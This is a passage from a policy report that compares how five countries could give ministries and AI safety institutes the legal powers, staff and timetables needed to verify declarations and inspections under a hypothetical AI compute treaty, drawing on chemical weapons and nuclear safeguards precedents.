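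If one of these start-ups declared a training run just below a treaty's threshold, an official who doubted the figure would work for a ministry that had paid for some of the computing, might own shares in the company and had presented its model as a national achievement. The minister who chairs the governance group would have the same interests. Shrivastava, who speaks for the safety programme, is also a senior ministry official and helps run the mission that funds the developers.

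A second problem is that companies can apply to host the institute's cells, and a company's cell might later test a competitor's model or see the competitor's declaration. No company is known to have a vote on the institute's findings, so the institute does not clearly fail the independence criterion. But it would have to keep confidential files away from company-hosted cells before taking on treaty work.

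Parliament could avoid much of this by placing the national authority outside MeitY, as India did with its chemical weapons authority. CERT-In would be less independent, because it belongs to MeitY, but it does not fund AI developers. An Act that named the agency and gave its head a fixed term would offer some protection against a minister who wanted to spare a favoured start-up.

### Indian developers, public computing and foreign-owned data centres

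India has a growing number of developers for an authority to watch. By July 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had identified 20 proposals for national models, 12 of them for large language models, according to Nadkarni. It had also granted 9.3 million hours of GPU time to 237 projects. (GPUs are the chips used to train most AI models.)

Whether these projects would need to file declarations depends almost entirely on the threshold. If every chip were an H100 running at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, all 9.3 million hours together would amount to about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. No project could reach a threshold of 10^26 with this computing time alone. But the average project would use about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, 14 times the reporting threshold in their draft treaty. India could therefore have more than a hundred publicly funded runs to declare under that treaty, but none under an agreement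 with a threshold of 10^26.

Publicly funded computing is the easiest place to start, because the mission already decides who receives it. Without a new law, the mission could require recipients to report each training run as a condition of the subsidy. By August 2025 it was offering more than 38,000 GPUs at reduced prices. The government was also building a secure cluster of 3,000 newer chips for "sovereign and strategic applications", which it might try to exempt from inspection on security grounds.

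Private computing is harder for the government to monitor than public computing, and may soon be far larger. In October 2025 Google announced a gigawatt-scale data centre campus in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. At about 1,000 H100s per megawatt, a one-gigawatt site could perform 10^26 operations in a little over a day. CERT-In's powers apply to data centres in India regardless of who owns them, so the agency could already ask Google for its customers' names if it needed them to prevent or investigate a cyber attack. It could not demand a list of chips for a treaty register, and Google could lawfully refuse a routine visit by CERT-In officials and foreign inspectors.

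## Dividing the work between ministry and institute: chemical and nuclear precedents

None of the five countries has a body with both the legal powers and the technical staff that an AI treaty would require. A government that joined such a treaty would have to combine the two, and it could draw on its experience with chemical weapons or nuclear safeguards, the checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. All five countries have national authorities for chemical weapons, and Japan and Korea also use specialised technical bodies for nuclear safeguards.

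### Three ways to divide the work

Parliament could make the institute itself the national authority. The officials who received a declaration would then understand it, and the treaty organisation would have one contact for legal and technical questions. This would be easiest in Canada, where the institute is already an office in a government department. Elsewhere, parliament would have to turn a research group into a regulator, with lawyers, inspectors and escorts on call.

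A ministry or regulator could instead be the authority and use the institute as its technical arm. The ministry would receive declarations, order companies to admit inspectors and answer to parliament. The institute would check calculations, test models and send experts on visits. Each would do mostly familiar work, and existing powers such as MSIT's and IMDA's would remain useful. But every case would pass between two organisations, so the law would have to define each one's role.

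The government could also create a new office and staff it partly with experts on loan from the institute. Placing the office outside the ministry that promotes the AI industry would reduce the conflicts of interest found in all five countries. But the office would start without files or experienced staff, and the borrowed experts might leave just as they had become familiar with the companies' sites.

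### The five chemical weapons authorities

None of the five countries made a research institute its chemical weapons authority. Japan's is a joint body of the foreign, economy and defence ministries, according to the economy ministry's page *Chemical Weapons*. The main laws include Japan's *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995), Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (1995) and India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act* (2000).

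| Country | Law | Who does the authority's work |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Act of 1995 | Three ministries, with the technical agency NITE |
| Korea | Act of 1996, later extended to biological weapons | The trade and industry ministry |
| Singapore | Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2000 | An office in Singapore Customs |
| Canada | Act of 1995 | The foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada |
| India | Act of 2000 | A separate authority, set up under the Cabinet Secretariat |

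Singapore separates regulation from scientific analysis in its work under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Singapore Customs licenses companies and collects their declarations, while a laboratory at DSO National Laboratories, a defence research organisation, analyses samples for the OPCW. Under an AI treaty, IMDA could handle licensing and declarations, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute could handle technical analysis.

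India's authority is the closest to a new office with borrowed staff. The government appoints its chairperson and directors and keeps control of it. The original Act let the central government appoint only the authority's own officers as enforcement officers, although state governments could supply others when directed to. A 2012 amendment let the central government also appoint other central government officers who met set criteria. The authority trains enforcement officers, so an official from another department can learn the work before going on a visit.

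The same approach might work for an AI authority in India, but it would not cover everyone the authority needed. Such a clause could make a CERT-In official an enforcement officer, but probably not a university researcher in one of the IndiaAI Safety Institute's cells, because the researcher is not an officer of the central government.

### How an inspection works under Canadian and Indian law

When the OPCW sends a team to a chemical plant in Canada, section 12 of the Canadian Act has the minister give each inspector a certificate stating the inspector's authority, legal immunities and any conditions on the visit. Section 13 lets the inspectors enter, at a reasonable time, any site that has supplied information under the Act. They do not need to suspect a violation, and they can install seals and monitoring instruments where appropriate.

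Section 14 allows the Canadian escort, during the visit, to order whoever controls the plant to open an area or container, let the inspectors copy records and take photographs, make staff available for interview, and provide samples. That person must comply. Anyone who knowingly misleads the inspectors or the escort, or wilfully obstructs the visit, commits an offence.

If the plant's manager refuses entry, section 15 requires a warrant. A justice of the peace can issue one without hearing from the company, on sworn evidence that the site qualifies for inspection, that entry is necessary and that the company has refused entry or probably will. In an emergency, the team can enter without a warrant if the conditions for getting one exist. The team can use force only if the warrant specifically allows it and a peace officer, such as a police officer, is present.

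Under section 16, the minister can send a notice requiring anyone reasonably believed to have relevant information to provide it by a set deadline. Section 17 makes that information confidential. Officials can share it without the owner's written consent only for limited purposes, such as enforcing the Act, meeting Canada's treaty obligations or protecting national security under a separate law. Nobody can be forced to produce it in an unrelated court case, so a competitor could not obtain a plant's secrets by suing its owner.

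Canada's Act also separates the authority from the people who represent it. The authority must be part of the federal public administration, but the minister can designate any "persons or classes of persons" as its representatives. Each representative receives a certificate listing the places they may enter. An AI law with the same clause would let Global Affairs Canada, or the planned digital safety commission, be the authority while the Canadian institute's staff acted as escorts. The clause could also cover an academic from CIFAR's programme for one difficult visit.

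India's law is similar in outline but gives officials more direct powers. An enforcement officer must accompany the international inspectors and help resolve anything unclear. Section 20 also lets the officer enter any building, "with such assistance as he considers necessary", to check whether a declaration is correct. The officer therefore does not need to suspect a violation and could probably bring a technical expert. Warrants are mainly for arrests and for searches related to suspected offences.

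The Indian authority can also demand regular reports by general order, a power CERT-In lacks for AI chips. It can order a chemical company to close or have its electricity cut off. Cutting off electricity would be a powerful sanction against a data centre, perhaps too powerful for a form filed late, because one building may serve hundreds of customers who had no part in the violation.

Section 4 of India's chemical weapons law would be a poor model for an AI treaty. It lets the government deny a request to inspect a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the inspection contrary to national security or India's economic interests. If an AI law contained the same exception, a government could keep inspectors away from a company just because the company was valuable to the economy.

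### How Japan uses NITE

The National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE) is the best precedent for J-AISI. It is a public agency under the economy ministry that evaluates industrial products and collects technical information about them. It also visits chemical plants for the ministry in two situations.

When OPCW inspectors visit a Japanese plant, the law lets the economy minister send NITE to observe. The minister tells NITE where to go and any other details it needs, and NITE's employees carry identification to show the company. NITE's *On-Site Inspection* describes the agency as "the main member of the Inspected State Party", so it evidently does much of the work of escorting inspectors. NITE may not be able to attend alone, because the same article of the law requires a ministry employee to be present.

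The minister can also send NITE on domestic inspections of companies licensed to make or use the most closely controlled chemicals. NITE may examine records, question staff and take small samples, and must report the results to the minister. A visit must be necessary to enforce the law, but the minister need not suspect the company of wrongdoing. These visits give NITE's staff regular practice between international inspections.

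A company that refuses an inspection faces a fine of up to 300,000 yen, about $1,900. A licensed manufacturer could lose much more, because the minister may revoke the licence of a company fined under the Act within the past three years. An AI developer in Japan has no licence to lose, so an AI treaty law would need larger fines to have the same effect.

The law lets OPCW inspectors put seals and monitoring devices in a licensed plant in the presence of a ministry employee, but it does not give NITE a role in this. Only the minister, not NITE, can order companies to submit the additional reports that Japan may need to answer the OPCW's questions. If an AI treaty used monitoring devices on chips, legislators would have to decide explicitly whether J-AISI's staff could supervise the installation.

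### Why IPA could not simply copy NITE

IPA, J-AISI's host, has a different legal form from NITE. Japan's *Act on General Rules for Incorporated Administrative Agencies* (1999) distinguishes agencies that carry out government tasks under close instruction from those that work more independently towards multi-year goals. NITE is in the closely instructed group, and its staff are national government employees. IPA works to a medium-term plan, and the general Act does not make its staff government employees.

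The difference affects how firmly a minister can direct the work. The government sets NITE's objectives every year, and the chemical weapons law lets the minister order NITE to correct how it carries out inspections. The government must also report NITE's full-time headcount to parliament every year, which would make it harder to let an inspection team shrink unnoticed. IPA's greater independence is useful for research, but a treaty with a 48-hour deadline needs an agency that must carry out an inspection when the minister orders one.

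IPA has some experience of investigating companies. *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構（IPA）への調査の要請について* (2023), from the economy ministry (METI), explains a change to the law on high-pressure gas that lets the minister ask IPA to find the cause of a serious cyber incident, or a suspected one, at an important gas facility. IPA first does a paper review of system logs and other evidence, then visits the site if necessary. IPA's operating rules, last amended in April 2025, include similar investigations for gas suppliers and electricity companies.

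This is useful practice for AI inspections, because inspectors would also have to read logs and judge whether a company's explanation fits them. But these investigations follow an incident or a suspicion, so they could not support routine inspections. The minister also "requests" an investigation from IPA, whereas the chemical weapons law lets the minister send NITE. The clause about requests to IPA does not itself require the company to let anyone in.

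IPA's operating rules are another obstacle, because they allow the agency to accept commissioned work only within the tasks listed in its statute. Those tasks include evaluating the security and reliability of computer systems, which might cover some model tests. It would be much harder to justify escorting foreign inspectors or checking a national chip register under that list. Parliament would therefore have to add the treaty tasks to IPA's statute, or to another law that the statute refers to, as it did for cyber investigations.

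Parliament could leave IPA's legal form unchanged, put a small group of J-AISI experts under ministerial instruction for treaty work, and treat them as public officials while they do it. In its nuclear inspection system, Japan has accepted organisations even more independent than IPA in this role.

### Nuclear inspections in Japan and Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. Each country must keep its own accounts of the material, and its inspectors often work alongside the IAEA's.

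In Japan, the Nuclear Regulation Authority is responsible for nuclear safeguards, but the Nuclear Material Control Center does much of the technical work. The center is a foundation, so it is further from the government than either NITE or IPA. The regulator has designated it under Japan's nuclear law to process operators' accounting data and carry out safeguards inspections. Its inspectors count and measure material at nuclear sites, and the regulator decides what to do about the results.

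In Korea, the Nuclear Safety Act establishes the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC) and gives it technical work on safeguards, export controls and the physical protection of nuclear material. KINAC examines operators' accounts and takes part in inspections for the regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission. If the Assembly gave the Korean AISI inspection tasks, the AISI could have a similar relationship with MSIT.

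KINAC's history also suggests that the choice of host matters. Until 2004 Korea's safeguards specialists worked in a centre attached to the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. That year Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the research institute had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without declaring it. The government moved the specialists out, and KINAC opened as a separate body in 2006.

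The Korean AISI is in a comparable position, because its host, ETRI, also does AI research. If ETRI trained a model large enough to declare, its own employees might have to check the declaration. MSIT could send someone else, but if ETRI became a major developer, moving the institute's inspection team out of ETRI would be safer than relying on exceptions.

### What the law has to give a technical body

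A treaty law should name the institute or describe the kind of body the ministry may use. Japan's chemical weapons law does this for NITE in separate provisions on international and domestic inspections, so a company that NITE inspects can look up the legal basis for the visit. A general duty to "support AI safety", like the ones most of the AI institutes have today, would give companies grounds to dispute every visit.

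The law also has to give the staff **official status**. India's Act treats the authority's employees and "any other person" carrying out functions under the Act as public servants. This would be particularly useful for AI, because a national authority might need a university researcher for a week but be unable to hire one permanently. Official status brings the researcher under the laws on bribery and misconduct in public office. Korea's AI Basic Act already has a similar rule for people doing entrusted work.

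Companies will want **secrecy duties with real penalties**. In India, a person who leaks confidential information obtained under the chemical weapons law faces at least a year in prison and possibly a life sentence. The maximum in Canada is five years in prison and a fine of C$500,000. Japan's general Act on public agencies sets a maximum of one year in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen for senior officers of agencies like NITE, whose duty of secrecy continues after they leave.

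For AI, the last detail may matter more than the length of the sentence. A tester who has seen one developer's training methods may soon get a job offer from another. A treaty law should therefore cover former employees and people on loan, and perhaps require a waiting period before someone who has handled a company's declaration can join a competitor. But a long waiting period would make recruitment harder, because the institutes already struggle to match the companies' salaries.

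Finally, **a minister or regulator has to sign the orders**. Under Japan's chemical weapons law, a company that objects to NITE's sampling can ask the economy minister to review it, which lets NITE's scientists concentrate on the evidence. Likewise, if a developer disputed an institute's estimate of the computation used to train a large model, the ministry would have to defend the decision in court.

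### Where chemicals and nuclear material are easier

Chemical and nuclear inspectors can check a company's account against physical material. A nuclear operator starts with a known stock, adds deliveries and subtracts shipments, and the result should match what inspectors measure. Chemical inspectors can look at the tanks and take samples, which may contain traces of a substance the company never declared.

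Training a model leaves much less for an inspector to measure. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s and says that half of them spent the past eight months answering customers' questions. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could instead have completed a training run of 10^26 operations. The number and type of chips would be the same in either case. Inspectors would have to rely on logs, network traffic, power use and staff interviews, and the company controls most of that evidence.

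Chips are closer to nuclear material, because they are physical objects that officials can count and trace through sales records. A ministry could probably maintain a chip register using ordinary inspectors with some training. It would need the institute much more to determine what the chips had been used for.

As a result, an AI institute would have more influence than NITE over the outcome of a case. A minister can understand a finding that a tank holds twice the declared amount of a chemical, but an opinion that a set of logs is "inconsistent with customer service" involves more judgement, and the ministry may have nobody who can question it. The law could require the institute to state its uncertainty and record its method, so that a second team could repeat the analysis.

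Chemical law is a better guide to the timing of reports. Japan requires companies to report how much of certain chemicals they expect to make in the coming year. If a company decides during the year to exceed the reporting limit, it must notify the minister first. A duty to declare a training run before it starts would therefore have a precedent, although research plans probably change more often than a chemical plant's production schedule.

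Secrets are harder to protect in AI inspections than in chemical ones. A chemical inspector may learn a valuable process, but a competitor would still have to build a plant to use it. Someone who copied a model's weights could run the model almost immediately on suitable computers. Inspectors should therefore work on the company's premises where possible, and the law should not give them as broad a right to take copies away as Canada's chemical inspectors have.

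### Gaps between the two bodies

A division of work can fail even if both bodies are competent. For example, a developer in Tokyo might declare a training run just below the threshold. The ministry could forward the file to J-AISI, assuming that the institute will check the computation. J-AISI could then test the finished model, find nothing alarming and assume that the ministry had already checked the figures. Neither body would have checked the figures or looked for an undeclared run.

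Japan's rules for NITE reduce this risk in inspections by requiring the minister to specify the site and NITE to report back. A similar AI law could require the ministry to give written instructions for each declaration, with a deadline and a list of the figures to check. If the institute could not do the work in time, it would have to say so, and the ministry would remain responsible for finding another expert.

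Canada's Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act lets the minister authorise another part of the federal government to collect chemical declarations, which is convenient if that department already deals with the companies. But if an AI developer sent training figures to the institute and chip counts to a ministry, each body might have only half of the evidence. The two bodies would need a shared file and one official responsible for comparing the figures.

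A new office would be especially vulnerable to staffing gaps because it would depend on experts who also worked for the institute. If a treaty inspection coincided with the institute's tests of an important new model, the institute might keep its best people for the tests. A loan agreement would have to give treaty work priority, or the office would need enough experts of its own for urgent visits.

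### Can testers also be enforcers?

The main argument for keeping the roles apart is that AI institutes still depend on companies' goodwill. A developer may share an unreleased model because it wants expert help and an early warning about dangerous behaviour. If the same testers could start a penalty case, the company's lawyers would probably limit what staff could tell them. Engineers might then answer only what they were asked and stop mentioning other odd results.

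That loss could be serious because legislators can only require information they have thought to describe. An engineer might notice a new kind of failure that no reporting category covers yet. Participants in the consultation on India's institute made a similar argument.

Voluntary cooperation is an unreliable basis for a treaty. Some companies in Japan declined to take part even in a state study that carried no penalties. Compulsory access would let the authority examine cautious and uncooperative companies as well as those that already take safety seriously.

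Separate offices would also protect companies less than they might expect. If the institute were the ministry's technical arm, the ministry could ask the institute what its testers had learned. A careful lawyer would therefore care more about what the government could do with the findings than about which body employed the testers.

IPA's work suggests that one organisation can combine assistance with investigation, at least in a related field. It trains people in cybersecurity and evaluates computer systems for a fee, and since December 2023 it has been able to investigate serious cyber incidents at gas and electricity companies. But IPA does not impose penalties, so its example is stronger support for giving an institute a role in inspections than for giving it the power to punish.

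On balance, the ministry should issue orders and penalties, and the institute should provide evidence. This would preserve more of the companies' trust than having the institute penalise the companies it tests, and it would still let the authority use compulsory access. The law would also need a rule on information from voluntary tests. For example, the ministry could agree not to penalise a company based solely on what it had volunteered, unless there was an immediate danger.

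Such a promise should not stop the ministry from acting on evidence it found independently. Otherwise, a company could gain immunity for an undeclared training run by mentioning it during a friendly test. It should also exclude treaty declarations, because companies are legally required to make them.

Separate teams for voluntary tests and treaty inspections would help, but an institute as small as J-AISI might not have enough people. If the same expert had to do both, the institute should at least assign them different companies for each. Where that was impossible, the ministry could borrow an expert from another country's institute, provided the developer's secrets had the same legal protection there.

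## How long each country would need: a worked timetable

Whichever way a government divided the work, it would need time to pass a law and hire people. No AI agreement with inspections exists, so estimating that time requires an invented one. The treaty used here is only an illustration. From the day it takes effect, each member must:

- name a national authority within 30 days
- declare, within 180 days, every training run above 10^26 operations and every AI data centre of 10 megawatts or more
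- admit inspectors to declared sites on five days' notice, starting in month 12

Satellites can reliably find sites down to about ten megawatts. These deadlines are fairly lenient compared with those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gave members 30 days to make their initial declarations and gives them only 48 hours' notice of some routine inspections.

### What today's law allows

In any of the five countries, the cabinet or a minister could name an authority by letter within 30 days. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 192 of the Convention's 193 parties have named one, including dozens whose laws were still incomplete. Most of the other duties need a new statute.

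| Country | Name an authority | Declare training runs | Declare data centres | Admit inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Now | New statute | New statute | New statute |
| Korea | Now | By decree for some developers, otherwise new statute | New statute | New statute |
| Singapore | Now | New statute | Partly through licences, once the 2026 law is in force | New statute |
| Canada | Now | New statute | New statute | New statute |
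| India | Now | New statute | New statute | New statute |

**Japan.** A Cabinet Office official would probably sign the letter asking a developer to list its training runs, and would cite Article 16 of the AI Act. If the company refused, the official could do little beyond sending another letter. Officials from the Cabinet Office and the foreign ministry could meet inspectors on arrival, along with an expert from J-AISI, but the group would need the operator's permission to enter the data centre. The planned bill would add a penalty for failing to comply with requests for reports. According to 日本時事新聞, however, its drafters thought it inappropriate to regulate AI development as such. They would therefore probably have to add a separate clause for training runs.

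**Korea.** The science minister could write to developers already covered by Article 32 of the AI Basic Act. MSIT could probably amend the decree so that their safety reports also had to state the amount of computation used in training. A company that left the figure out would then be suspected of a violation, and MSIT could investigate, order it to comply and eventually fine it. This would not work on an operator that only rents out chips. MSIT officials and experts from the Korean AISI would meet the inspectors, but the officials could not insist on entering a site where nobody suspected a violation.

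**Singapore.** IMDA's chief executive would sign. Once the new licences are in force, IMDA will know about nearly every site covered by this treaty, because the licence thresholds are 10 megawatts or lower. It would not know from the licences alone which sites contained AI chips. IMDA could write to ask about training runs, but could not require an answer. Its officers could meet the inspectors and bring a tester from the Singapore institute, but no known law would let them take foreign inspectors into a data centre without the operator's consent.

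**Canada.** The minister for AI could write to developers, but companies could legally ignore the letter. Officials from the Canadian institute could escort inspectors, but an operator could turn them all away. The government could require reports only from data centres it helps fund.

**India.** MeitY could send a non-binding request, or CERT-In could send an order backed by a possible prison sentence. The order would be lawful only if it served a cyber security purpose, and a company's lawyers would soon point out that a treaty declaration does not serve one. No official would have a clear right to bring inspectors onto a company's site.

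If every company cooperated, all five countries could meet most of the treaty's requirements without a new law. They need one to deal with any company that refuses and to give inspectors legal protection while they work. OPCW's *National Implementation Framework* (2019) lists inspectors' privileges and immunities among a member's obligations, and a civil servant cannot grant these by letter.

### Elapsed times of recent digital laws

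In these estimates, the legal work and the staffing start on the same day. A country is ready when both are finished and its officials have carried out a practice inspection. Recent laws give some idea of how long the legal work would take.

| Law or bill | Main dates | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Act | Study group from July 2024; bill on 28 February 2025; passed on 28 May; full force on 1 September | 7 months to the bill, 3 to passage, 3 to full force |
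| Korea's AI Basic Act | In subcommittee in November 2024; passed on 26 December; in force on 22 January 2026; grace period until at least 22 January 2027 | About 1 month to passage, 13 to force, at least 12 of grace |
| Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill | Consultation from 1 July 2026; passed on 7 October | 98 days |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Introduced in June 2022; reached committee in April 2023; lapsed in January 2025 | 10 months to committee, 31 to failure |
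| India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act | Draft in November 2022; passed in August 2023; rules in November 2025; main duties from May 2027 | 9 months to passage, 27 to the rules, 18 to the main duties |

None of these laws is a perfect model for a treaty law. Japan's AI Act came into force quickly partly because it contained no penalties, so companies had little to prepare for. India's data protection law covers far more businesses than an agreement on frontier AI would. Singapore's consultation began with a finished draft that officials had presumably spent months writing.

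The estimates allow two months for drafting in the fast case and seven in the slow case, both based on Japan. The fast figure is the sum of two steps that each took Japan about a month. The government turned its interim report of 4 February 2025 into a bill by the end of that month, and the 2026 working group took a month to go from its first meeting to an outline. The slow figure is the time from July 2024, when the study group started work, to the bill.

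Neither figure includes the time a government takes to decide it wants a law. According to *日本のAI法制* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026), the Japanese cabinet adopted an AI plan on 14 July 2026 that called for "active and constant" review of the system. The working group first met three and a half months later. A government that waited that long after signing a treaty would lose more than a quarter of its year to prepare for inspectors.

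After drafting, **Japan** would need six months in the fast case, as long as its AI law took to go from bill to full force in 2025. The slow case allows three months in the Diet and then 13 months before the law takes effect, the same gap as in Korea, because companies would have more to prepare for under a law with penalties and a right of entry.

In **Korea**, the Assembly could amend a law already in force, so the fast case allows one month in the Assembly and six months' notice, about half what the original Act gave. The slow case repeats the original Act's full 13 months and adds a 12-month grace period.

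**Singapore's** fast case uses the 98 days of the 2026 bill, rounded to three months, and assumes the treaty powers start as soon as parliament passes them. The slow case adds 13 months' notice, because parliament might give data centre operators time to adapt, as the government has promised for the new licences.

**Canada** has no recently passed law in this field on which to base an estimate. Its fast case assumes that a treaty bill could become law in ten months, the time the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act took to reach committee. That would require the government to make the bill a priority. In the slow case, the first bill lapses after 31 months, a second passes in ten, and companies get 13 months' notice.

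In **India's** fast case, passing the bill takes nine months and writing the rules takes another six. The six months is an optimistic guess, since the data protection rules took 27 months. The slow case assumes the whole process takes as long as the data protection law did from start to finish.

### How fast an institute can hire

Suppose the authority needs 12 people: four to check declarations and two escort teams of four, so that one team can be on leave or at another site. This would suit a country with a few dozen large data centres. India and Canada might eventually need more.

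J-AISI is the only institute with published figures showing its pace of hiring. It grew from nothing in February 2024 to 31 people in April 2026, or about 1.2 a month. At that pace, hiring 12 people would take ten months. The government plans to add 29 people in fiscal 2026, or 2.4 a month, which would cut the time to five months.

But an institute cannot give every new post to treaty work. In December 2025 the Liberal Democratic Party wanted developers around the world to commission J-AISI to evaluate frontier models before release, and wanted the institute to build up its cyber security expertise. Both tasks would require the same engineers as a treaty team. If J-AISI kept growing at its past pace and assigned half its new staff to treaty work, it would take 20 months to assemble the 12.

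The estimates therefore apply Japan's figures, five months for the fast staff track and 20 for the slow one, to all five countries. This is an assumption for the other four. India's institute may take longer because its formal status is still unclear, while Singapore could be faster if it assigned existing IMDA officers to the work. The Japanese figures also make J-AISI's staffing look slightly faster than it was, because some of its 31 people hold other posts.

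The practice inspection adds two months in the fast case and four in the slow one. Officials would choose a willing data centre operator, give five days' notice and have colleagues or foreign experts play the inspectors. The escorts would take them to the site, compare the number of chips with the declaration and settle which logs the inspectors could read. Two months would allow one visit and time to correct mistakes. In four months, the team could repeat the exercise at a different kind of site, such as a building where the tenants own the machines.

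### Fast and slow estimates

All figures are in months from the day the government begins drafting. The law track takes at least as long as the staff track in every case, so the time for the practice inspection is added to the law track.

| Country | Law track, fast | Ready, fast | Law track, slow | Ready, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 7 + 3 + 13 = 23 | 23 + 4 = 27 |
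| Japan | 2 + 6 = 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 7 + 3 + 13 = 23 | 23 + 4 = 27 |
| Korea | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 7 + 1 + 13 + 12 = 33 | 33 + 4 = 37 |
| Canada | 2 + 10 = 12 | 12 + 2 = 14 | 7 + 31 + 10 + 13 = 61 | 61 + 4 = 65 |
| India | 2 + 9 + 6 = 17 | 17 + 2 = 19 | 7 + 9 + 27 + 18 = 61 | 61 + 4 = 65 |

If drafting started on the day the treaty took effect, Singapore, Japan and Korea could be ready for inspectors in month 12, but only if almost everything went well. The order of these three means little, because a single parliamentary recess could change it. Even in their fast cases, Canada would be about two months late and India about seven.

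The declarations would cause trouble sooner, because they are due after six months. Only Singapore could have a law in force by then, with about a month left for companies to fill in the forms. Korea could collect some figures on training runs through its existing safety reports, but it would have no list of data centres. The other governments would have to send whatever companies chose to tell them. If one company refused, the declaration would be incomplete, and the treaty organisation might not know.

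The slow figures depend heavily on a few decisions. Korea's would fall from 37 months to 25 without another one-year grace period, which MSIT could avoid by announcing early that its lenient treatment of companies would not extend to treaty duties. Canada's would fall from 65 months to 34 if the first bill did not lapse. India's includes 27 months of waiting for rules, so the government could save more time by publishing draft rules with the bill than by hurrying the bill through Parliament.

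The estimates also assume that the institutes start hiring before the law passes. A cautious finance ministry might refuse to pay for inspectors who have no powers yet. Hiring would then have to wait for the law, and Japan's fast estimate would rise from 10 months to 15 (8 for the law, 5 for hiring and 2 for practice). Its slow estimate would be 47 months. Governments could avoid much of this delay by hiring people to test models or study data centres and giving them inspection duties later.

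### How late countries were with the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sims, 2003) reports that by the end of 2001, more than four and a half years later, 59 parties (41%) had told the OPCW what measures they had taken to implement the convention. By February 2003 the number had risen to 82 (55%).

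These figures count reports, and a country could have had a good law without reporting it. But the laws were often poor. According to Sims, only 42 parties (28%) had legislation covering all the key areas in early 2003. Of 86 parties that answered an OPCW questionnaire, 11 had no law to enforce any of the treaty's basic prohibitions.

Progress since then has been slow. In July 2025, 130 parties had laws covering all the initial measures, only two more than OPCW (2024) had counted a year earlier. At that pace, the remaining 63 would take more than 30 years. The OPCW relies on countries' own reports, and only nine of the 27 that had reported no law replied to its latest request for information. It adopted its current criteria in 2013, so the older and newer counts are not strictly comparable, but both suggest that many governments join a treaty and then neglect the domestic work.

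These averages are too pessimistic for the five countries here. Many of the late parties have little chemical industry and few officials to spare, whereas all five of these countries have a law and a working authority. Their own dates are a better guide. Japan and Canada passed their laws about two years before the Convention took effect, Korea the year before, and Singapore and India about three years after.

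Japan, Canada and Korea had time to do this because governments began signing the Convention in January 1993, more than four years before it took effect. Japan also had an unusual reason to hurry. A religious group released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway 16 days before Japan promulgated its law on 5 April 1995. A serious AI accident might make parliaments hurry too, and the fast figures would then look more realistic.

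The record on the chemical weapons treaty supports a long estimate for India and casts doubt on the short one for Singapore. Singapore can pass a law in 98 days when it wants to, but its chemical weapons law came more than 27 months after the treaty, which is longer than its slow case assumes. The government may have given that law a low priority. It might give an AI agreement a higher one because it has invested so much in data centres and AI testing, but that is not guaranteed.

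Drafting a law quickly can also make it worse. When Britain consulted the public on its chemical weapons bill in 1995, the debate led to a clause that binds officials, soldiers and ministers as well as companies, according to Sims. Korea's AI Basic Act exempts military systems, and India is building a computing cluster for "strategic" uses, so a treaty law for AI would probably need a similar debate. A government that allowed two months for drafting might copy the usual exemption without noticing that it conflicted with the treaty.

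Delays can continue after a country passes the law. Of the 90 countries that declared chemical activities for 2024, 21 filed late, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Singapore filed on 4 April 2025, four days after the deadline. It also missed the next deadline, in March 2026, after warning the OPCW that it expected difficulties. Japan, Korea, Canada and India filed on time in both years.

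A four-day delay does little harm in chemical verification. In autumn 2025 all five countries filed their declarations of planned activities for 2026 before the deadlines, and Singapore filed for some of its plants more than a month early. This matters for AI because the most useful declarations would also be about the future. But a chemical declaration of past activities is due only once a year. If an AI treaty required a new chip register every 90 days, an authority with a small staff would have four deadlines a year and might be late more often.

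### When each bill would have to start

A country that wants to leave two months for a practice inspection needs its law in force by month 10. The treaty's declarations require the law by month 6, and even that would leave companies no time to prepare. Counting back from these deadlines at each country's fast pace gives these latest dates for its bill to enter the public or parliamentary stage.

| Country | Time from that stage to force | To receive inspectors in month 12 | To file declarations in month 6 |
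|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 months | Month 7 | Month 3 |
| Japan | 6 months | Month 4 | The day the treaty takes effect |
| Korea | 7 months | Month 3 | 1 month before |
| Canada | 10 months | The day the treaty takes effect | 4 months before |
| India | 15 months | 5 months before | 9 months before |

Outside Singapore, then, a government that waited for the treaty to take effect before drafting a bill would be too late for the declarations. The safest course is to pass the law before ratifying. A treaty could encourage this by setting a long interval between signature and entry into force, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. But AI develops much faster than the chemical industry, and companies could complete many large training runs during a four-year wait. Negotiators might prefer to start the reporting duties early and give countries longer to prepare for inspections.

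Japan may be able to save time because its government is already preparing a bill to amend the AI Act. According to IT之家, the government planned in November to publish its overall reform plan by the end of 2026, but 日本時事新聞 had reported in October that the details of stronger AI governance would come only after the new year. If the bill followed the 2025 calendar, it would reach the Diet at the end of February 2027 and take full effect that September. No treaty text is likely to exist by then, but the Diet could still include in the bill a power to demand regular reports and a right of entry for routine checks. A later treaty law could then be much shorter.

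### Early signs of delay

One of the clearest warnings of delay would be a bill that let officials demand reports but not enter a data centre. The country could perhaps file declarations under such a law, but it would have to return to parliament before it could admit inspectors. Even at the fast pace, a second law would take another five months in Singapore and eight in Japan. Legislators may be tempted to leave out the power of entry because companies object to it most, and the outline of Japan's current bill does not list it.

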